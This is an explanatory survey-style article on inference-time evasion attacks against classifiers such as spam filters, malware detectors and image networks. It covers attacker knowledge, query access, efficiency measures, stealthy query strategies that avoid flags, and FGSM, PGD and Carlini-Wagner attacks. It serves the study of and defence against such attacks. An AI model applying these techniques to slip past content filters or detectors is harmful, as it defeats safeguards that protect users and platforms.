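# Evasion attacks at inference time: how an attacker's knowledge of a deployed model changes attack efficiency

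## What an evasion attack is

An evasion attack gives a trained machine-learning model an input crafted to produce a wrong output. The attacker does not change the training data or the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model computes. Researchers have built such attacks against spam filters (the oldest case), malware detectors and image classifiers. How well an attack works depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model.

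A statistical spam filter gives every word a weight, which is positive for words common in spam and negative for words common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. A sender whose advertisement is blocked can leave the original text unchanged and append words with negative weights until the sum drops below the threshold. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, worked out how many words that takes. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, which derives each weight from how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which fits all the weights together to separate the two kinds of mail.

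Random dictionary words backfired. Spammers had already stuffed so much mail with them that they made a message look more like spam. A sender with no access to the filter does better by comparing public texts and picking words that are frequent in news articles or Usenet posts and rare in a public archive of spam. A sender who can submit test messages, and see which ones pass, does better still. This sender starts from a legitimate message and turns it into a spam message one word at a time until the filter's verdict flips. The message at that point sits barely on the spam side of the threshold, so it works as a measuring instrument: add a single word, and if the message now passes, the word has a negative weight. A longer version of the procedure plays good words off against bad ones to find those with the largest weights. Lowd and Meek estimated what each sender must add to get half of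 the blocked spam through:

| Sender's access to the filter | Naive Bayes: words added | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words added | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, public texts only | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Test messages, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Test messages, best words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

These figures are extrapolated from the typical weight of the words on each list, not counted from delivered mail. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spams on ordinary mail at the same rate of false alarms, yet nine words were enough to defeat it. Its training had produced a few very large negative weights, the largest of which provided 63% of what the median blocked spam needed to pass, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on the sender's business. Lowd and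 Meek thought 100,000 test messages reasonable for a word list that carries 10 million emails, but 10,000 possibly too many against a filter that guards 1,000 accounts.

### Loss, gradient and budget

A classifier is a function that assigns an input $x$ to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers compute a continuous score first. The spam filter compares one score with a threshold, and an image network typically computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. A loss function $\ell(x, y)$ measures how badly the model's output on $x$ fits the label $y$. It is zero or close to zero when the output is right and grows as the output gets worse. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the total loss over the training examples is small.

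The evasion attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and changes the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x \ell(x, y)$, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each component of the input (a pixel, a word count) increases. Moving the input slightly along the gradient therefore raises the loss. For a linear filter with score $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient of the score is the weight vector $w$ for every message, so one list of good words works for any spam. In a neural network, the gradient depends on the input, so attacks recompute it as they change the input.

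Without some limit the exercise would be trivial, since the spammer could replace the advertisement with a birthday greeting. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm:

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where $x'$ is the altered input. The $L_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all components, the $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one component. A budget quoted without its norm means nothing. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used the $L_1$ norm for two quite different tasks. On PDF files it counted the keywords that the attacker added. On small images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each with grey levels from 0 to 255, they allowed a total change of 5,000 levels, or about six per pixel if the attacker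 spread it evenly. Real objects bring further rules. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add.

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer, so it maximises $\ell(x', y)$, where $y$ is the correct label, within the budget. A targeted attack seeks a particular wrong class $t$, such as "speed limit sign" for an image of a stop sign, so it minimises $\ell(x', t)$. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, calls these error-generic and error-specific evasion. The two goals coincide when there are only two classes, as in spam filtering. Older security papers instead use "targeted" for an attack aimed at one input or a small set of inputs, whatever the wrong answer.

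An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misjudges it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case", and "intentionally worst-case" is the most important part of that description. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compares deliberate changes with random noise on handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Evasion attacks can also make larger changes, such as adding 112 words to a spam message.

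### Poisoning and the theft of training data

A poisoning attack targets the training process. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues sent a filter emails packed with dictionary words. The filter's owner correctly labels these as spam and retrains on them, so ordinary words acquire spam scores and the filter starts to block legitimate mail. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, accuracy fell so far that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter on. Poisoning changes the model and so affects other people's mail, whereas an evasion attack affects only the crafted input.

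The older literature does not make this distinction. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, used "poisoning" both for adding words to a spam message to get it past a filter and for corrupting the filter's word statistics. The term now refers only to the second.

Other attackers try to learn about the people in the training data. Given a classifier for some disease, they try to determine whether a particular patient's record was in the training set, or to reconstruct the record. These are usually called "inference attacks", which is confusing because "inference" also means running a trained model on an input. Inference attacks are named for deducing private information, and in federated learning they often happen during training, so they are not always inference-phase attacks, which take place while the model is running.

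### One category, two aims

Surveys use the term inference-phase attacks for both causing wrong outputs and collecting evidence about the model. This grouping goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which classifies attacks first by their influence on training. Causative attacks alter the training process through its data, while exploratory attacks leave training alone and use "probing the learner or offline analysis" to discover information. In the paper's running example, an intrusion detection system flags suspicious network traffic, and an exploratory attacker looks for an intrusion that the system fails to flag. To find one, the attacker has to learn something about where the system draws its boundary. The exploratory category includes both learning about the model and evading it because neither alters training.

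Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020) adopted this for federated systems in *Threats to Federated Learning*. They described "evasion/exploratory attacks" that either make the model produce wrong outputs or gather evidence about its characteristics, and wrote that success depends largely on the information the attacker has about the model. The rest of their survey covers the training phase.

The grouping makes sense, but it hides a difference in effort between probing and evasion. In the spam case, the 3,083 test messages in the table are exploratory probing, in which the attacker queries or observes a deployed model to learn its features, parameters or behaviour. The evasion attack is the advertisement that later goes out with 59 extra words. The first row of the table shows a sender evading the filter without any probing, and someone who only wants a copy of the filter may probe it without ever sending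 spam.

### From spam to images

The people who built the first statistical spam filters already disagreed about what an attacker could know. In December 2002 Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian spam filtering, argued that spammers could not dilute their messages effectively, because the most innocent words (names of friends, terms from one's work) differ for each recipient and spammers cannot discover them. At a conference at MIT in 2004, Graham-Cumming presented a test of this claim on POPFile, his own filter. When he added random words without using feedback, 0.04% of the modified spam was delivered. He then put a web bug in each message, a remote image that tells the sender the message has arrived, and trained a second Bayesian filter on which words had got through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that worked. Graham was right that guessing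 is ineffective, but spammers could discover the words through feedback if the recipient did not block remote images.

For some years attacks of this kind covered linear filters and a few close relatives. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues extended them to any classifier with a differentiable score by following the gradient, and tried the method on detectors of malicious PDFs. A linear detector almost always failed after the attacker had added five to ten keywords. The same year Szegedy and colleagues found the problem in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They posed it the other way round, fixing the wrong label and looking for the smallest change that produces it:

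$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $l$ the chosen label, $r$ the change and $m$ the number of pixel values. They could only approximate the solution, but for every network and image they studied, they found a change that was hard to see and caused a misclassification. In one set of examples, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled altered pictures of unrelated things as ostriches.

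### One round of federated averaging

All of these attackers stand outside the system and have to find out about the model or do without. Federated learning, in which clients keep their data and a server combines their model updates, puts some potential attackers inside. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones, so that a keyboard could learn from what people type without uploading the text. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats the same round many times:

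1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters, $w_t$.
2. Each selected client trains this model on its own data. It splits the data into batches and, for each batch $b$, moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It may go through its data several times.
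3. The client uploads the resulting parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$ for client $k$. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages what comes back, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples $n_k$:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the participating clients hold between them. The average is the model that the server sends out in the next round. Suppose three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, and one particular parameter comes back from them as 2.0, 1.0 and 4.0. Its new value is $0.6 \times 2.0 + 0.3 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 4.0 = 1.9$.

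Federated averaging needs the broadcast in step 1 because the clients' models have to start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate samples of 600 images and averaged their parameters. When the two classifiers had started from different random parameters, the average was a bad model. When they had started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. Every participating client therefore has to receive the actual parameters, which give it a working copy of the model. Some other schemes avoid this. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which clients exchange their models' predictions on a shared public dataset.

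*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a typical deployment on phones sends copies of the model to 50 to 5,000 devices per round, and to between 100,000 and 10 million devices over the whole of training. Each phone will probably take part only once. When the clients are hospitals or banks, there are typically 2 to 100 of them, and each may take part in every round.

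The design protects the clients' data from the server, but it also gives every client the model, including dishonest ones. An outsider who uses the same model through an app may see only its answers, or may also know the type of model and have some similar data to train a copy on. Any of these attackers can attempt the same attack, so the question is how much each additional piece of knowledge helps.

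## What an attacker can know and how efficiency is measured

An attacker can know some parts of a classifier and not others. *Wild Patterns* lists four parts and writes the attacker's knowledge as

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ is the feature set (the quantities the system computes from a raw file or message), $f$ is the learning algorithm and its training objective, and $w$ is the trained parameters. A hat marks a stand-in for the real component. An attacker who knows $\mathcal{X}$ and $f$ but has to collect similar data and train on them has $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$. This training produces a surrogate model, which the attacker attacks in place of the target.

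The parts of an attacker's knowledge overlap. Someone with the training data, the features and the algorithm can retrain a simple linear classifier and get nearly the same parameters, and an attacker who already has the parameters can compute gradients without the data. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) examined what knowledge published attacks assumed, and marked training data as irrelevant to a well-known attack that uses the parameters.

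Even an attacker who has only estimates, marked by a hat on every symbol, knows something about the target model. If a malware detector runs each program and watches its behaviour, adding code that never executes will not change the verdict, so the attacker has to know, or find out, that the detector looks at behaviour. With image classifiers, the kind of feature is obvious because the features are the pixels.

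Researchers often assume that the attacker knows at least the algorithm and the features, as *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) observes, but security companies tend to hide the features. Suciu and colleagues describe a commercial malware detector with a published architecture and private data from customers' machines. Anyone can compute some of its features, such as a program's system calls, but others, such as reputation scores, are undisclosed.

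Knowledge of the defence is a fifth part of what an attacker can know, separate from the other four. A company may put a detector in front of its classifier to reject suspicious inputs, and an attacker can have every parameter of the classifier without knowing that the detector exists.

### Knowledge, capability and queries

Knowing a feature is different from being able to change it. Suciu and colleagues separate the two in their FAIL model, named for features, algorithms, instances (the training examples) and leverage, which is the set of features the attacker can modify. One of their test systems predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, partly from public vulnerability databases that an attacker can read but not edit. An attacker can also change a secret feature indirectly, without seeing its value.

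Query access is harder to classify as either knowledge or capability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists it as one of six attacker capabilities in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. But attackers use queries to gain knowledge, and *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) treats feedback on the classifier's decisions as a way to learn more about the system. It seems best to call query access a capability that produces knowledge, where each query adds to the attacker's effort.

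How much it produces depends on the answers. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers whose parameters the attacker lacks. They used four questions:

- Can the attacker query the model before sending the final input?
- Does an answer contain only the predicted label, the confidence scores of the top few classes, or the scores of all classes?
- Does the attacker's own data come from the same distribution as the training data, from a partly overlapping one, or from an unrelated one?
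- Is there enough of it to train a useful model?

Pretrained models are included as a side question because an attacker who downloads a model trained on data like the target's benefits from data they never had.

Most of the 164 attacks fall into a few combinations of answers. Suya and colleagues found none that assumes the attacker has plenty of data from an unrelated or partly overlapping source, although this is probably the usual situation. For example, someone attacking a hospital's image classifier can download ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, but not the hospital's scans. Suya and colleagues also found only one attack designed for models that return just their top few scores, as commercial services commonly do.

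### A linear classifier with 1,000 weights

A small example shows how much these kinds of knowledge help an attacker. A linear classifier blocks an input when its score, $w \cdot x + b$, is above zero. It has 1,000 features, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1, an $L_\infty$ budget. The input scores 0.4, so the attacker must lower the score by at least 0.4.

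An attacker who knows all the weights moves every feature against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the score by 0.001, and together they lower it by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 0.1 \times 1000 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

Now suppose that the attacker has only a surrogate, which has the right sign for 75% of the weights. Then 750 moves lower the score by 0.75 and the other 250 raise it by 0.25. The net shift is 0.5, still enough. With a share $p$ of the signs right the shift is $2p - 1$, so this attack works as long as the surrogate gets at least 70% of them right. (Real weights differ in size, and a surrogate that is right about the large ones will do better than its share of correct signs suggests.)

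Random signs mostly cancel. The shift they produce has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $0.001 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. A shift of 0.4 is more than twelve standard deviations from the mean, so guessing the signs practically never works.

An attacker who sees exact scores can work out the weights and the offset $b$ with 1,001 queries. The first gives the score of the unchanged input. The other 1,000 each change a different feature to find its weight, and $b$ follows by subtraction. These queries need not stay within the budget, which applies only to the input the attacker finally sends. An attacker who sees only the verdict cannot do this, because changing one feature by 0.1 moves the score from 0.4 to 0.399 or 0.401, and the input stays blocked. This attacker first has to find an input close to the threshold, as Lowd and Meek's spam sender did.

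| What the attacker has | Shift at a budget of 0.1 | Smallest budget that works | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Surrogate with 75% of signs right | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Random signs | 0 on average | none that is reliable | 0 |
| Exact scores | 1.0 | 0.04 | 1,001 |

An attacker who knows the model can still fail if they can't change enough of the input. If they can change only 300 of the features, the largest possible shift is 0.3, and the attack fails even if they know every weight.

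### White, grey and black boxes

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the model's answers to queries. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, but researchers disagree about what that knowledge includes.

In *Wild Patterns*, the grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but not the data or the parameters. In *DAFAR* (2021), which proposes a defence, the grey-box attacker has the whole undefended classifier but doesn't know that a defence is in place. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) traces this definition to a paper by Meng and Chen. In *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018), the grey-box attacker knows the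 defence method as well as the parameters and architecture. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, use "gray-box" for a technique that uses intermediate versions of the model to make adversarial examples.

NIST counts several kinds of attacker as grey-box. One knows the architecture but not the parameters, and another knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. The second can compute every gradient, so for evasion the attack is white-box. NIST's general definition of white-box includes knowledge of the training data, but the definition in its chapter on evasion requires only the architecture and parameters. NIST also classes adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence, as white-box. It divides query attacks into score-based and decision-based. In decision-based attacks, also called label-only, the attacker sees only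 the predicted class.

The term "black-box" is nearly as ambiguous. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) applies it to an attacker who knows the distribution of the training data and trains a local model on it, which is close to what *Wild Patterns* calls grey-box. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, note that there is no agreement on whether an attacker who sees probabilities still counts as black-box. The sensible remedy is to state exactly what the attacker has, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) recommends for black-box papers and Ling and colleagues recommend for grey-box ones.

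Two cases show why the label alone is not enough. The first is a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that keeps the parameters encrypted. This is black-box because the attacker lacks the parameters, but nobody limits, logs or charges for the queries. If the model is the linear classifier above and returns exact scores, the attacker has all the weights after 1,001 queries and the attack becomes white-box. Copying a deep network takes far more queries. Suya and colleagues mention a method that uses at least 4 million on networks trained on small images. That many could be prohibitively expensive through a paid service, but in an enclave they would only take a long time.

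In the other case, a company downloads a public model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further, on private data. If the company retrains only the last layer, an outsider already has most of the real parameters. This fits the definition in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023), where a grey-box attacker knows the architecture, some layers' parameters, or both. If the company retrains every layer, the outsider may have no correct parameters but still have an excellent surrogate. Suppose that fine-tuning reversed 100 of the linear classifier's 1,000 signs. The public weights would still have the correct sign in 90% of cases, and an attack based on them would shift the score by 0.8. The attack would fail only if fine-tuning reversed more than 300 signs. Its success depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the model, which the term "grey-box" does not specify.

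### Five measures of efficiency

Researchers compare attacks on at least five measures:

1. Attack success rate at a fixed budget: the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. From the defender's side the matching figure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under that attack and budget.
2. The smallest change that works, usually as a median over many inputs.
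3. The number of queries to the target.
4. Computing time on the attacker's own machine.
5. Exposure to detection, for instance the number of queries that the target flags as malicious.

In the linear example, the first two measures can give different results. At a budget of 0.1, the attacker with all the weights and the one with the surrogate both succeed, so their success rates are equal. But the smallest change that works is 0.04 for the first attacker and 0.08 for the second. At a budget of 0.05, the surrogate attack fails, so the success rates differ too.

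Which of two attacks is more efficient can also depend on how small a change the attacker needs. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compared two label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier. RayS needed 328 queries to bring the median change down to 8/255 of the pixel range in the $L_\infty$ norm, and HopSkipJump needed 3,591. But RayS is a greedy search that gets stuck before it finds very small changes, so with enough queries HopSkipJump finds smaller ones. RayS is therefore better for an attacker who needs a modest change quickly, and HopSkipJump for a researcher measuring how close the model's decision boundary is.

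### What a flagged query costs

Counting queries treats them all alike, and for many targets this is wrong. A social network that screens uploads for nudity will happily accept holiday photographs. An upload that it flags may cost the sender the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \, c_{\text{flagged}}$$

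where $c_0$ is the base cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one. In their tests at least half of the queries in existing attacks came back flagged, and in one attack 84% did.

An attacker can trade one kind of query for the other. Label-only attacks repeatedly measure where the verdict changes on a line between a harmless input and a blocked one. Suppose the attacker wants that point to within a thousandth of the line's length. Binary search, which halves the interval each time, takes about 10 queries, and about half of them land on the blocked side. Walking from the harmless end in steps of a thousandth may take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Two walks, a coarse one and then a fine one, take at most about 63 queries with two flagged. Putting these counts into the formula gives the cheapest method for each price:

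| Search method | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cheapest when a flagged query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | 5 | less than about 18 times the base cost |
| Coarse walk, then fine walk | 63 | 2 | about 18 to 940 times |
| One fine walk | 1,000 | 1 | more than about 940 times |

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks on this principle. The trade-off was good for RayS: flagged queries fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 on their three benchmarks, while total queries rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. Against a commercial nudity detector, the stealthy version needed 79 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32/255, compared with 172 for the original. The trade-off was much worse for the stealthy version of HopSkipJump for the $L_2$ norm, which cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and multiplied unflagged queries by 350 to 1,400.

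Two papers criticise this result. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that some stealthy attacks send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that the unflagged queries also have a cost. The formula does include them, but Debenedetti and colleagues often set the base query cost, $c_0$, to zero in their experiments, so the objection has merit. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender. Whether 79 would be enough depends on the company's monitoring. The experiment on a commercial detector could not settle this, because the detector charged the same for every query and penalised none.

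### Comparing attacks by running time

Attacks computed on the attacker's own machine usually improve an input step by step, and researchers commonly compare them after an equal number of steps. Suya and colleagues argue that attackers want the highest success rate they can get with their time and money, and have no reason to care about the number of steps.

To test the difference, they ran transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes an adversarial example on a surrogate model and uses it against the target. They used four networks as surrogates and 100 ImageNet pictures as inputs. When the goal was a particular wrong class, the attack MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 steps each. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both ran for 30 minutes per batch of five pictures. With enough steps, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%,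 in less time than the slower Admix-FGSM needed for the conventional 40 steps.

An attacker can't easily tell when to stop. The examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, while success against the target was still low and climbing, so stopping then would have given up much of the possible success. The loss on the surrogates was no better a guide. Against one target that had adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the surrogates kept moving in the attacker's favour.

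The ranking of query attacks can also depend on whether efficiency is measured in queries or running time. BayesOpt builds a statistical model of where adversarial examples are likely to lie and uses it to choose each query, which takes a lot of computation. Against a standard image network that returned only labels, it had a higher success rate than RayS at low numbers of queries, but RayS did significantly better when measured by local running time. When the network returned all its scores, however, a simpler method called Square Attack beat BayesOpt on both measures, so there isn't always a trade-off between queries and time.

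Running time is also an imperfect measure because it depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written. Counting forward calls (running the model) and backward calls (computing a gradient) avoids this problem but misses whatever else the attack computes. Either measure would improve on common practice. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, note that papers introducing new attacks test them with differing numbers of calls, which can unfairly favour one attack over another. Extra computation also helps less as more is added. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), trying more candidate changes per step raised the success rate only up to a point, because the gradient had already identified the most important positions.

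Real attackers may instead be trying to save effort. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detectors, where outsiders can neither obtain gradients nor submit queries. The practical attack there is to make changes without any knowledge of the model. This is good evidence about low-effort attacks on closed systems, but it has less bearing on a model that the attacker can run locally.

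### When more information gave worse results

Published attacks sometimes do worse with more information about the target, even though an attacker can always ignore the extra information. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a target that returns a confidence score only for its top class. The attacks had to produce a chosen wrong class and could use up to 100,000 queries. The adapted attack clearly beat the only earlier attack designed for this setting, but it mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the label.

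The attacker can see the chosen class's score only while that class ranks first, so the attack has to start from a picture of that class and move gradually towards the original picture while keeping the class in first place. SignFlip also keeps the chosen class first, but it ignores the score. The adapted attack uses the score to decide when to move closer. It needed a new rule for this because the earlier attack's rule failed when Suya and colleagues tried it. The method is young, so its defeat does not show that a top-class score is worthless to an attacker. With scores for every class, the best attacks almost always succeeded within 10,000 queries, while the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time.

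Comparisons between attacks can also mislead when the attacks start with different knowledge. ODS-RGF's developers reported that it beat Square Attack, but they had given it four surrogate models, while Square Attack had none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way they could, trying transfer attacks first and running Square Attack only on the pictures where those failed. This cut the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117, with success still at 100%. ODS-RGF averaged 1,242 queries and succeeded on 97.7% of pictures.

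## Attacks with full access to the model

A white-box attacker can run their own copy of the model and check that an adversarial example works before sending it, so they do not need to query the target. The main white-box algorithms either raise the model's loss as far as possible within a limit on how much the input can change, or look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

### One gradient step

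The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses a single gradient:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x, y))$$

The fast gradient sign method treats the loss as linear near $x$. If $g$ is the gradient, a small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $g \cdot \delta$. An $L_\infty$ budget limits each component separately, so the best choice is to move every component by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, because moving it leaves the budget for the others unchanged. The predicted rise is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, the same sum as for the linear classifier with 1,000 weights, and it grows with the number of pixels.

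This is the best possible attack on a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For deep networks it is only an approximation of the best attack. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites error rates on ImageNet that stayed between 63% and 69% as the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255.

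The likely reason is that the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the loss at the end of a long step. These networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more linear pieces along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard test, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

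$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the nearest input within the budget. For an $L_\infty$ budget, it clips each component to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. For images, the attacker also clips each pixel value to the valid range.

Take a classifier with two features that gives the wrong answer whenever the score

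$$s = 2x_1 + x_2 - 0.75\,x_1 x_2$$

exceeds 5. The attacker uses $s$ as the loss. The original input is (0, 0), the budget is 3 and the step size is 2. The gradient is $(2 - 0.75x_2,\; 1 - 0.75x_1)$.

| Step | Gradient | After the step | After projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 3 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | (4, 0) | (3, 0) | 6 |

Two steps are enough. FGSM would have gone straight to (3, 3), where the score is only 2.25, because it computes the gradient only once, before its second component changes sign. Two more steps of PGD would reach (3, −3), where the score is 9.75, the highest that the budget allows.

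PGD can also get stuck. A run that starts from (0, 3) moves to the corner (−3, 3) and stays there with a score of 3.75, which is too low. Attackers therefore start several runs from random points within the budget and keep the best result.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Longer and repeated runs still lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained digit classifier, from 93.2% with one run of 40 steps to 91.8% with one run of 100 steps and 89.3% with 20 runs of 100 steps.

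### Carlini and Wagner's minimisation

PGD needs a budget in advance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead returned to Szegedy and colleagues' problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen class $t$. Gradient methods cannot use that condition directly, because the output class jumps from one value to another. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a continuous function $f$ that is zero or negative only when the attack has succeeded, and added it to the distance:

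$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \, f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the network's score for class $i$ before it converts the scores to probabilities, so $f$ measures how far the score for $t$ is below the highest score. The attacker sets the constant $\kappa$ to zero unless the goal is to make the model confident in the wrong answer.

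The attack works better with scores than with probabilities, because small changes to a confidently classified image hardly affect the probability of $t$. With one probability-based function, the gradient averaged about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to start the search was therefore about a million times too large later, and the distance had no real effect on the search. The best of the seven functions that Carlini and Wagner tried was about three times better than the worst.

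They used binary search to find the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds. They wrote $x' = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$ and searched over $w$, because any $w$ gives pixels between 0 and 1.

In the $L_\infty$ version, penalising only the largest pixel change makes the search alternate between two pixels, reducing one change while the other grows. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% after each success.

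### Undefended image classifiers

Evaluations of image classifiers commonly use $L_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner set no fixed budget when they compared three attacks on ordinary networks, each aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class. The iterative attack in the table is essentially PGD without random starts. The mean change includes only successful attacks.

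| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: mean change | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 51% | 7.4/255 | 2% | 16/255 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100% | 3.6/255 | 99% | 2.6/255 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 3.3/255 | 100% | 1.5/255 |

Both many-step attacks needed, on average, less than the usual budget to make the model output a randomly chosen wrong class. When any wrong class counted as success, even FGSM succeeded on every ImageNet picture, with a mean change of about 1/255. This is consistent with the survey's lower error rates because Carlini and Wagner tried many values of $\epsilon$ on each picture and kept the smallest that worked.

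Undefended models are still as vulnerable as they were then. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reported that the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image network, fell from 82.17% to 0.31% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) found that digit classifiers without the paper's defence essentially collapsed under PGD at a budget of 0.20.

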